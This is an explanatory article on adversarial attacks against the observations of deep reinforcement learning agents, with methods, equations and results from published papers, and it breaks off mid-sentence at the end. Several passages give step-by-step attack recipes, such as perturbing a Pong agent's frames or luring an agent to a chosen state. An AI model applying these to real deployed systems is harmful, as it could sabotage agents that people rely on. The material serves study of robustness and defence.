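# Adversarial attacks on what deep reinforcement learning agents observe, and training to resist them

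## What are adversarial inputs, and how does a deep reinforcement learning agent use what it sees?

An adversarial input is an input to a machine learning model that an attacker has altered, usually by very little, so that the model produces a wrong output. Research on these inputs developed around image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign" or "ostrich". Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act. The network receives information about its surroundings and picks an action, and training then adjusts its weights according to the rewards that follow. An agent that plays a video game from the screen is internally quite similar to an image classifier. It takes in pixels and outputs a score for each of a few options, but its options are joystick moves, and each move affects the next picture. Since 2017, researchers have used attacks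 first developed on classifiers against such agents.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$, and a wrong label $l$, and look for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier return that label:

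$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to approximate the solution. It succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although pixel values had changed by an average of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

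The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, as a comparison with random noise shows. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers misclassified all of the images that the optimiser had altered by an average of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors in the same network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. This explanation also led to an attack that needs much less computation than earlier ones. Consider a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. Suppose the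 attacker may change each input number by at most $\epsilon$, a limit written as $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ and called the perturbation budget. The attacker changes the output the most by moving every number by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each number stays fixed.

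The game-playing agent described below receives 28,224 numbers at a time. If all the weights have the same magnitude, a perturbation that matches their signs moves the weighted sum 28,224 times as far as changing one number would. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves only $\sqrt{28{,}224} = 168$ times as far as it would from changing one number. The matched perturbation is therefore 168 times stronger than random noise of the same size.

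Real networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear pieces because those are easier to train. So an attacker can treat the network as linear in the neighbourhood of a given image. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make small, for a network with weights $\theta$, input $x$ and correct label $y$. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally works out how to adjust the weights, can just as well compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the sign of that gradient and makes one step of full size:

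$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST images with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a noticeable change that leaves the digits readable. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. In their best-known example, a much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the label of a colour photograph.

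FGSM relies on the linear approximation holding across the whole budget, and it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any number more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from a random point inside the budget. For five images in each of two datasets, they repeated it from 100,000 such points, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. From these results they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone will find much worse inputs than PGD does, though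 they acknowledged that gradient steps could miss isolated points that are much worse.

### Access to the victim, and transfer

Both methods need the victim network's weights to compute a gradient. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks, and those without it are called black-box attacks. Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network also fools another trained for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues found this between networks of different design and between networks with no training images in common. In their tests on MNIST, though, examples made for one model raised another's error rate to anywhere from 2% to 87%.

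Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the same linear behaviour. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a shallow, purely linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers did not claim that linearity explains all shared mistakes.

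An attacker can exploit transfer without any training data from the victim's owner. The recipe comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker

1. collects a few plausible inputs and asks the victim for their labels;
2. trains a substitute network on these pairs;
3. uses the substitute's gradients to generate further inputs where its output changes fastest, has the victim label those too, and retrains;
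4. computes adversarial examples on the substitute, white-box fashion, and sends them to the victim.

A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabeled 84.24% of the resulting images. The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the method to pairs of substitute and target models that included decision trees and support vector machines. With only 800 queries, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on an Amazon service and 88.94% on a Google one.

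### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean images and their FGSM versions equally in the loss, and regenerated the FGSM versions as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues later warned that such an evaluation is not fully reliable. In their experiments, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

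Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single problem in two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst loss small when averaged over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. A theorem from optimisation theory justifies this update when the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a typical network, so the evidence for the method is that training did reduce the adversarial loss.

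On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they allowed changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. It scored 64.2% on images made by running PGD on an independently trained copy. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy on clean images, and accuracy under attack fell as the attack grew stronger. These results are from 2017 and don't show how well the best classifiers perform now, but a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still cites evidence that more sophisticated attacks can defeat state-of-the-art defences.

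### An agent that plays Pong

Pong is a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console in which each player moves a paddle and scores when the other misses the ball. It was one of seven games that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where a neural network learned to play from the screen alone.

The state is the true condition of the game, including where the ball is, how fast it is moving, where the paddles are and what the score is. On an Atari, all of this fits into 1,024 bits of memory, as *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) notes. The agent receives only an observation, which starts as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The software converts the image to grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84, and stacks it with the previous three frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The stack contains 84 × 84 ×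 4 = 28,224 numbers.

Many papers write $s$ for this stack and call it the state. This loose usage is harmless until someone alters the frames. It then becomes misleading, because the alteration changes the stack but not the ball's real position.

The agent uses the observation to choose an action. In Pong, it can move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still. The game runs at 60 frames a second, and the agent of Mnih and colleagues chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. After each action, the environment (here the game) moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward $r$, which is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 otherwise.

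Most actions thus earn nothing at once, and a bad move may cost a point only a second or more later. Reinforcement learning handles the delay by working with the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ to the end $T$ of the episode, which for Pong is one game:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 60 decisions (four seconds) from now counts for about 0.55. Researchers usually train on the discounted sum of rewards and report the undiscounted sum, which is the final score. In Pong, this score ranges from −21 to 21. In tests by Mnih and colleagues, random play averaged −20.4, an expert human −3, and their agent 20.

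The Q-value ties a single action to everything that comes after it. It is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_t \mid s_t=s,\; a_t=a,\; \pi\big]$$

If the ball is heading for the bottom corner and the paddle has just enough time to reach it, "down" has a high Q-value and "up" a low one, because "up" leads to a lost point. The true Q-values depend on the state, but a trained network can only estimate them from the pixels, so an attacker can change the estimates by changing the pixels.

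### What DQN, PPO and DDPG learn

Three training algorithms recur throughout the research on attacks and defences.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns Q-values. It takes the stack of frames and outputs one estimate per action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm draws past experience at random from a memory and moves each estimate slightly towards the reward that followed plus the discounted best estimate at the next step.

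*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns action probabilities directly, along with an estimate of the expected return. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than about 20% in one update.

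Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint of a robot. DQN is poorly suited to these because it would have to search infinitely many actions for the highest Q-value at every step. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) instead trained two networks, an actor that outputs one action and a critic that estimates that action's Q-value. The critic's gradient gives the direction in which the actor should shift the action to raise its Q-value. They tested DDPG mainly in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with walking and reaching tasks, where an observation may be a short list of joint angles and speeds instead of an image.

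The letter $\epsilon$ also stands for PPO's clipping range and for the share of random moves a DQN agent makes while exploring. Neither is related to the attacker's budget.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Wu and colleagues list five targets for attacks on such systems: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. If the agent has finished training and the attacker leaves both its weights and the game alone, two points on the loop remain:

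$$s_t \;\rightarrow\; o_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{attack on the observation}}\; \tilde o_t \;\rightarrow\; \pi \;\rightarrow\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{attack on the action}}\; \tilde a_t \;\rightarrow\; s_{t+1},\, r_t$$

At the first point, the attacker replaces the observation $o_t$ with $\tilde o_t = o_t + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ stays within the budget $\epsilon$. This is the same attack used on classifiers, applied to an agent's observations. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) first carried it out on trained agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The perturbation doesn't directly change the ball's position or the score, so it does damage only if it makes the policy choose a different action and that action leads to a worse outcome.

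At the second point, the policy receives the true screen and chooses well, but the environment carries out a different action. For example, the agent picks "down" and the paddle moves up, or a motor delivers slightly more torque than the policy specified. The attacker does not have to fool the network, but the next observation is accurate, so the agent can try to correct for the paddle's wrong position. An attacker who alters observations can falsify that observation too.

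## Do attacks built for image classifiers work on trained agents?

Attacks built for image classifiers do work on trained agents, with very little adaptation. The main obstacle is the lack of correct labels. FGSM needs the right answer to compute its loss, but nobody has labeled each frame of Pong with the right move. Rewards can't replace the labels, because a lost point doesn't identify the frame where the agent went wrong. An attacker therefore has to use something else as the label.

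### Replacing the label with the agent's own choice

Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action, meaning the one with the highest probability under its policy. They assumed that a well-trained agent usually picks a good action, so pushing it towards any other action will usually do harm. Call the preferred action $a^*$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a label that puts all its weight on $a^*$, which comes to

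$$J(\theta, o) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

This loss rises as $a^*$ becomes less probable, so a step along its gradient makes the agent less likely to take the action it would otherwise have taken. The rest of FGSM stays the same. Researchers had already used this substitution on image classifiers when the attacker did not know the true label. It makes an attack on a single decision look almost identical to an attack on a classifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) later relied on this resemblance to design a defence for DQN in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

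DQN needs one more change, because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A slight change to a pixel almost never alters which action comes out on top, so the agent's choice stays exactly the same and the gradient is zero for nearly every input. Huang and colleagues solved this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(o,b)}}$$

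These probabilities change smoothly with the Q-values, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. Only the attacker computes the softmax, and the agent chooses its actions as before.

To attack a DQN agent that plays Pong, the attacker goes through the same steps at every decision:

1. Intercept the stack of four frames and run it through a copy of the victim's network.
2. Note the action with the highest Q-value and treat it as the label.
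3. Apply the softmax, compute the loss, and use backpropagation to get its gradient for each of the 28,224 input numbers.
4. Add $\epsilon$ to each number whose gradient is positive and subtract it where the gradient is negative.
5. Give the altered stack to the agent, which chooses its action from it.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent has only two actions, "down" and "up", and prefers "down". Let $g(o) = Q(o,\text{down}) - Q(o,\text{up})$ be the gap between their Q-values. The gradient of the loss is then

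$$\nabla_o J = -\,p(\text{up} \mid o)\,\nabla_o g(o)$$

The probability in front is positive, so it doesn't affect the signs, and FGSM moves every input number in the direction that shrinks the gap.

Now suppose that "down" leads by 0.02, and that near the current observation the gap is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights of average magnitude 0.001. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attacker can shift the gap by

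$$28{,}224 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 0.028$$

"Up" now leads by about 0.008, so the paddle moves the wrong way. An attacker who could alter only the newest of the four frames would shift the gap by about 0.007, and "down" would still lead.

The weights in this example are made up, and real networks are less linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the success of such attacks to networks being nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the FGSM perturbation than in random directions. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) mapped which action a Pong agent chose as they moved a single frame along the FGSM direction and a random one. The map was a patchwork of small regions, whereas a linear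 model would have produced a few large ones with straight edges. The example is therefore best read as an explanation of how thousands of tiny changes can add up, and experiments are needed to show that the attack works.

The example also shows that an attack can change an action without doing much damage. If the Q-values are accurate, choosing "up" instead of "down" once lowers the expected return by only 0.02 points, because the agent can correct the mistake at its next decision. Kos and Song's agent had six actions but only three distinct effects on the paddle, so swapping one "up" action for the other made no difference. To do more damage, an attacker has to keep the agent from recovering, for example by attacking at every step, or attack when a single mistake would greatly reduce the return. The return under attack is therefore a better measure of an attack than the share of actions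 it changes.

### How far returns fell in the first tests

Huang and colleagues measured returns on the Atari games Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, limits how much the policy may change in one update. In A3C, many copies of the agent play in parallel, and the network learns both a policy and an estimate of the expected return. All the agents had the same network architecture, so architecture can't explain differences between the algorithms.

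For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy good enough to keep. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

They also compared three limits on the perturbation: the usual limit on the change to each number, a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm), and a limit on the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the $\ell_1$ norm). They scaled the last two so that changing every number by $\epsilon$ would exactly reach the limit in each case.

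| Norm | Budget at $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Form of the strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.001 for each number | Every number changes by the same amount |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length of 0.168 | Each number changes in proportion to its gradient |
| $\ell_1$ | Total change of 28.2 | The few numbers with the largest gradients change as far as they can |

In many cases, the $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's return by half or more. Agents were vulnerable in every game and with every training algorithm tested. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, particularly to $\ell_\infty$ attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, while TRPO and A3C agents were somewhat more resistant. Each combination of game and algorithm had at most three policies, so one or two unusual training runs could have influenced this ranking.

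The $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$. Its budget of 28.2 is enough to turn about 28 input numbers from black to white. In one Pong example, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. The comparison favours this attack, because any perturbation that fits within the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ budget also fits within the $\ell_1$ budget. It is also the easiest of the three to see. Even so, *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) later confirmed that changing very few pixels can greatly reduce an agent's performance. In the game Breakout, altering one pixel of a frame reduced the return by more than 50% for policies from all four training algorithms tested.

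### What survives rounding to 8 bits

An ordinary digital image can't store a brightness change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8 bits per pixel, there are 256 brightness levels, spaced 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so rounding to the nearest level undoes the change.

Huang and colleagues pointed this out as evidence that nobody could see the perturbation. But it also limits who could carry out the attack, because someone who tampers with the screen, the camera or a stored 8-bit image can't make a change this small. The attacker has to alter the pixel values after the software converts them to decimals and before they reach the network, and an intruder with that access probably has easier ways to make the agent lose. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input. The results at 0.001 therefore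 show a real flaw in the networks, but they are weak evidence about what an outside attacker could do.

An attacker needs a budget of at least 1/255 to move a pixel by a whole brightness level. In the worked example, that budget would shift the gap by 0.11 instead of 0.028. Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended DQN agents at this budget with ten-step PGD. The average return over 50 episodes fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 on Bank Heist.

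So the vulnerability doesn't depend on changes too small to store. These tests used both a stronger attack and a larger budget, so they don't show how well a single FGSM step would work at 1/255. PGD can also leave a pixel's value between two levels, so an attacker working with 8-bit images would have to allow for rounding. Coarser rounding erases larger changes, and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) later based a defence on this.

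Tampering with the screen is also harder because the attacker can alter each frame only once, and that alteration has to work for all four decisions during which the frame stays in the stack. Huang and colleagues' method computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at every decision, so their attacker can alter the same frame in four different ways.

### Attacks without the victim's weights

An adversarial image made to fool one classifier often fools others, but there was reason to doubt that attacks would also transfer between agents. Two classifiers can learn from the same images, whereas an agent gathers its own training data by playing. Its starting weights and training algorithm both affect which situations it meets, so two agents that play equally well might have learned to rely on different features of the screen.

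Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of black-box attacker. Both could train their own policies in the same game and use them to compute perturbations. One knew the victim's training algorithm, its settings and its network architecture, but not the random starting weights. The other also didn't know the algorithm, and used a policy trained with a different one.

Attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed from another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than a white-box attack, which uses the victim's own weights. Perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games, especially at larger values of $\epsilon$. With the $\ell_1$ limit, they were nearly as effective as the white-box attack in most cases. All the policies shared one network architecture, so these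 tests may overstate how well an attack would transfer to a victim of unknown design.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, found that perturbations made for one DQN trained on Pong often worked on another. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels to push the network towards an output the attacker chooses. On observations from the agent's memory, JSMA produced the chosen action every time. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected the second network. But that network had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experience, so this was an easier test than that of Huang and colleagues, whose agents had each played their own games.

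An attacker who can send observations to the victim and read its outputs doesn't have to rely on transfer between independently trained agents. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways of using such access. The first adapts the substitute-network attack on classifiers by training the substitute to imitate the victim's Q-values. In the second, the attacker estimates the gradient directly by making each pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and recording how the output changes. On TORCS, a driving simulator, both did more damage than perturbations from an independently trained agent.

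The direct method is slow because it takes two queries for each pixel, or 14,112 for a single 84 by 84 image. Large gradients tend to cluster in parts of the image, so Xiao and colleagues sampled some pixels at random and then explored the neighbours of those with large gradients. This reduced the number of queries to between about 1,200 and 6,000 per image, with similar results. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second would still act long before most attackers could finish.

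### Steering what an agent learns

Behzadan and Munir also used transfer to attack an agent while it was still learning. Their attacker can change the pixels but not the score. The attacker knows the reward function and the input format, but not the agent's weights or exact architecture.

Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN with reversed rewards to get a policy that loses at Pong, and sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. Once the victim starts playing, the replica trains on the same experience. After each move, the attacker looks up what the losing policy would do next and uses JSMA on the replica to find a perturbation that gives this action the highest Q-value. The attacker then shows the victim the altered frames.

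The attack exploits how DQN updates its value estimate for the current step, which depends on its highest estimate for the next step. If the perturbation transfers, the action with that highest estimate is the one the attacker chose. The victim then learns from a wrong estimate of the next step's value, and the error can spread to its estimates for earlier steps.

In their experiment, the victim's reward soon dropped below that of an undisturbed DQN, and the victim kept losing until the end. This is good evidence that altered observations can ruin training, but weaker evidence that an attacker can install a policy of their choice. The chosen policy was to lose, and an agent that had failed to learn would also lose. A policy with a distinctive behaviour, such as always staying in the top half of the screen, would have shown whether the victim had learned the attacker's policy or just failed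 to learn. The undisturbed agent wasn't strong, as regular training took about 1.5 million iterations to bring its winning average to 51% against a simple computer opponent.

### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues altered every observation. Kos and Song asked whether an attacker could succeed by altering fewer, using an A3C agent that played Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels. Like Huang and colleagues, but independently, they used the agent's preferred action in place of the label. They first confirmed that the direction of the change matters for agents, as it does for classifiers. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the agent's score, while FGSM succeeded with much smaller changes.

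With $\epsilon = 0.001$, they then compared three ways of saving effort:

- **Altering every tenth frame** and leaving the rest alone did not work particularly well. The agent had nine clean frames in which to recover.
- **Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it** on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one each time. This saves computation, but the attacker still alters every frame.
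- **Altering only frames where the agent expected a high return** worked very well, although the attacker altered only a fraction of the frames.

The third method uses the value function $V(s)$, the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. A3C learns an estimate of this value during training, and in Pong the estimate rises when the agent is close to winning a point. The attacker computes the estimate from the clean frame and adds the perturbation only when the estimate exceeds a threshold, which Kos and Song set at 1.4. This altered about 120 frames per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame altered about 125 but did far less damage, so the attack was more effective because of its timing.

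The attacker needs the agent's value estimates as well as its policy, and would have to find a suitable threshold for each new agent and game. A high value is also an imperfect guide to when to attack, because the expected return can be high even when the next action matters little. When the ball is already past the opponent's paddle, for example, the value is high but the agent can't change the outcome. The gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions would measure more directly how much the next action matters.

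The attacks by Huang and colleagues and by Kos and Song could also be improved in how they choose actions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) classes both as untargeted, because they push the agent away from its preferred action without selecting a replacement. The action the agent takes instead may be nearly as good.

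## What more can an attacker do against an agent that acts over many steps?

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, but some of an agent's wrong actions reduce its return far more than others. Suppose the ball is close to a Pong agent's paddle, and the agent estimates Q-values of 0.90 for "down", 0.85 for "stay" and −0.80 for "up". An attacker who only makes "down" less likely may cause the agent to choose "stay", which lowers its estimated return by 0.05, whereas making it choose "up" lowers the estimate by 1.70.

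An episode also gives the attacker choices that a single image doesn't. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the attacker can decide at every step whether to interfere, which makes $2^L$ possible schedules for an episode of $L$ steps. Because each action changes what the agent sees next, an attacker can also cause a series of errors that leads the agent to a state no single error would have led to.

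### Waiting for the moment that matters

Lin and colleagues began by writing down the ideal attack for someone who may alter at most $\Gamma$ observations:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde o_t = o_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $b_t = 1$ means that the attacker interferes at step $t$. Nobody can search all the schedules in a long episode, so they used a rule of thumb. At each step, the attacker computes how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

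$$c(o_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid o_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o_t)$$

For a DQN agent, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker interferes only when $c$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, so a higher threshold means fewer altered frames. The attacker then uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method, developed for image classifiers, to find a small perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest probability.

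In the Pong example, the agent had no strong preference at step 25, while the ball was far from its paddle, and a perturbation there had no effect on the reward. At step 84 the agent strongly preferred "up". A perturbation switched its action to "down", and the agent missed the ball. Across five Atari games, with agents trained by DQN and A3C, the timed attack lowered the reward as much as an attack on every frame while altering about a quarter as many frames. Altering fewer frames also gives a defender fewer chances to notice the attack.

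The preference $c$ is a better guide than the value threshold that Kos and Song used, but it's imperfect for an agent that learns action probabilities, because training can push the probability of an action close to 1 even when the alternatives are only slightly worse.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

An attacker may want a particular outcome and not just a low score. Lin and colleagues give the example of steering a self-driving car into a certain obstacle. Their luring attack, which they call the enchanting attack, starts from an image of the target state and a number of steps $H$ in which to reach it. Beforehand, the attacker trains a network to predict future video frames of the game from the current frame and a sequence of actions. During play, the attacker then repeats four steps:

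1. Sample 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions and predict the frame that each would lead to.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose predicted frames are closest to the target image, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat this for a few rounds.
3. Take the best sequence and perturb the observation so that the agent chooses its first action.
4. Let the game move on, then plan again from the new state.

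The attacker plans again at every step, so it can recover when a perturbation fails. The agent reached the target more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The method depends on how well the network predicts the game, and prediction gets harder as $H$ grows or when much of what happens on the screen doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

### Aiming for the worst action

An attacker who only wants a low return doesn't need to predict video, because the agent's Q-values already estimate what follows from each action. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, defined the worst action $a_w$ as the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state, and an attack as any perturbation that makes this action more likely. For discrete actions, the attacker lowers the loss

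$$J(\tilde o) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid \tilde o)$$

The loss function used by Huang and colleagues only made the best action less likely, so in the Pong example above, the agent could have chosen "stay". Lowering the loss described here pushes the agent towards "up".

Pattanaik and colleagues also tried an attack without gradients. The attacker samples random perturbations, checks which action the agent would choose under each, and keeps the one whose action has the lowest Q-value. This lowered returns, and using the gradient lowered them further. Agents were more resistant when they replaced the deep network with radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped functions of the observation. Such a model is linear in its weights but nonlinear in its inputs, so this result is consistent with the idea that linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable.

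Earlier attacks on agents had all used images. These attacks also worked on short lists of numbers, which give an attacker far fewer values to change. An observation in Hopper, a MuJoCo task with a one-legged robot, has 11 numbers. If the weights are equal in size, a perturbation that matches their signs is only $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ times as strong as random noise, compared with 168 times for a stack of Atari frames. This may be one reason researchers use larger budgets in these tasks, typically 0.05 to 0.15 on normalised observations.

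A robot with continuous actions has no list of actions from which to pick the worst, so the attacker follows the gradient of the critic's Q-value. Zhang and colleagues write the attack as a form of PGD:

$$\tilde o^{\,k+1} = \Pi\Big(\tilde o^{\,k} - \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde o^{\,k}}\, Q\big(o,\, \pi(\tilde o^{\,k})\big)\Big)$$

The policy receives the altered observation $\tilde o^{\,k}$, but the critic receives the true one, $o$. This corrects an error in the original gradient attack, which gave the altered observation to both. The difference shows up when one applies the chain rule. With the correction, the gradient has a single part:

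$$\nabla_{\tilde o}\, Q(o, \pi(\tilde o)) = \Big(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \tilde o}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(o,a)\Big|_{a=\pi(\tilde o)}$$

When the Q-value is computed at the true state, the attack can lower it only by changing the agent's action. In the uncorrected version, the gradient also includes how the Q-value changes with the observation itself, which steers the attack toward observations that look like bad situations. In Pong, that might be a picture in which the ball has almost passed the paddle. But the attack doesn't move the real ball, and an agent shown this picture may still move the right way. Pattanaik and colleagues had avoided this mistake in their random-sampling attack, which scores every action at the true state. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected gradient attack more successful.

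PPO makes the problem worse because its critic estimates only the value of a state, $V(s)$, not the value of an action. An attacker who uses this critic can only search for observations with a low estimated value.

### Attacks that don't rely on the agent's own critic

An attack that uses the agent's critic fails if the critic is inaccurate or its gradients are uninformative, and the agent then looks more robust than it is. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't use the critic.

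The maximal action difference (MAD) attack finds the observation that changes the policy's output the most. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A PPO agent for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu(o)$ comes from the network and whose covariance $\Sigma$ (its spread in each direction) is the same for every observation. Maximising the divergence then amounts to

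$$\max_{\tilde o}\; \big(\mu(o) - \mu(\tilde o)\big)^{\!\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(\mu(o) - \mu(\tilde o)\big)$$

so the attacker pushes the mean action as far as possible, with more weight on the joints that normally vary least. At the clean observation the difference is at its minimum of zero, and so the gradient there is zero too. The attacker therefore adds random noise to the gradient steps to get started.

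Because MAD uses no estimate of reward, it can find a large change in action that does little harm. The Robust Sarsa attack supplies the missing estimate by training a new critic. The attacker runs the agent, records what it does, and learns the Q-values of its fixed policy with Sarsa, an older algorithm whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The training loss has two parts:

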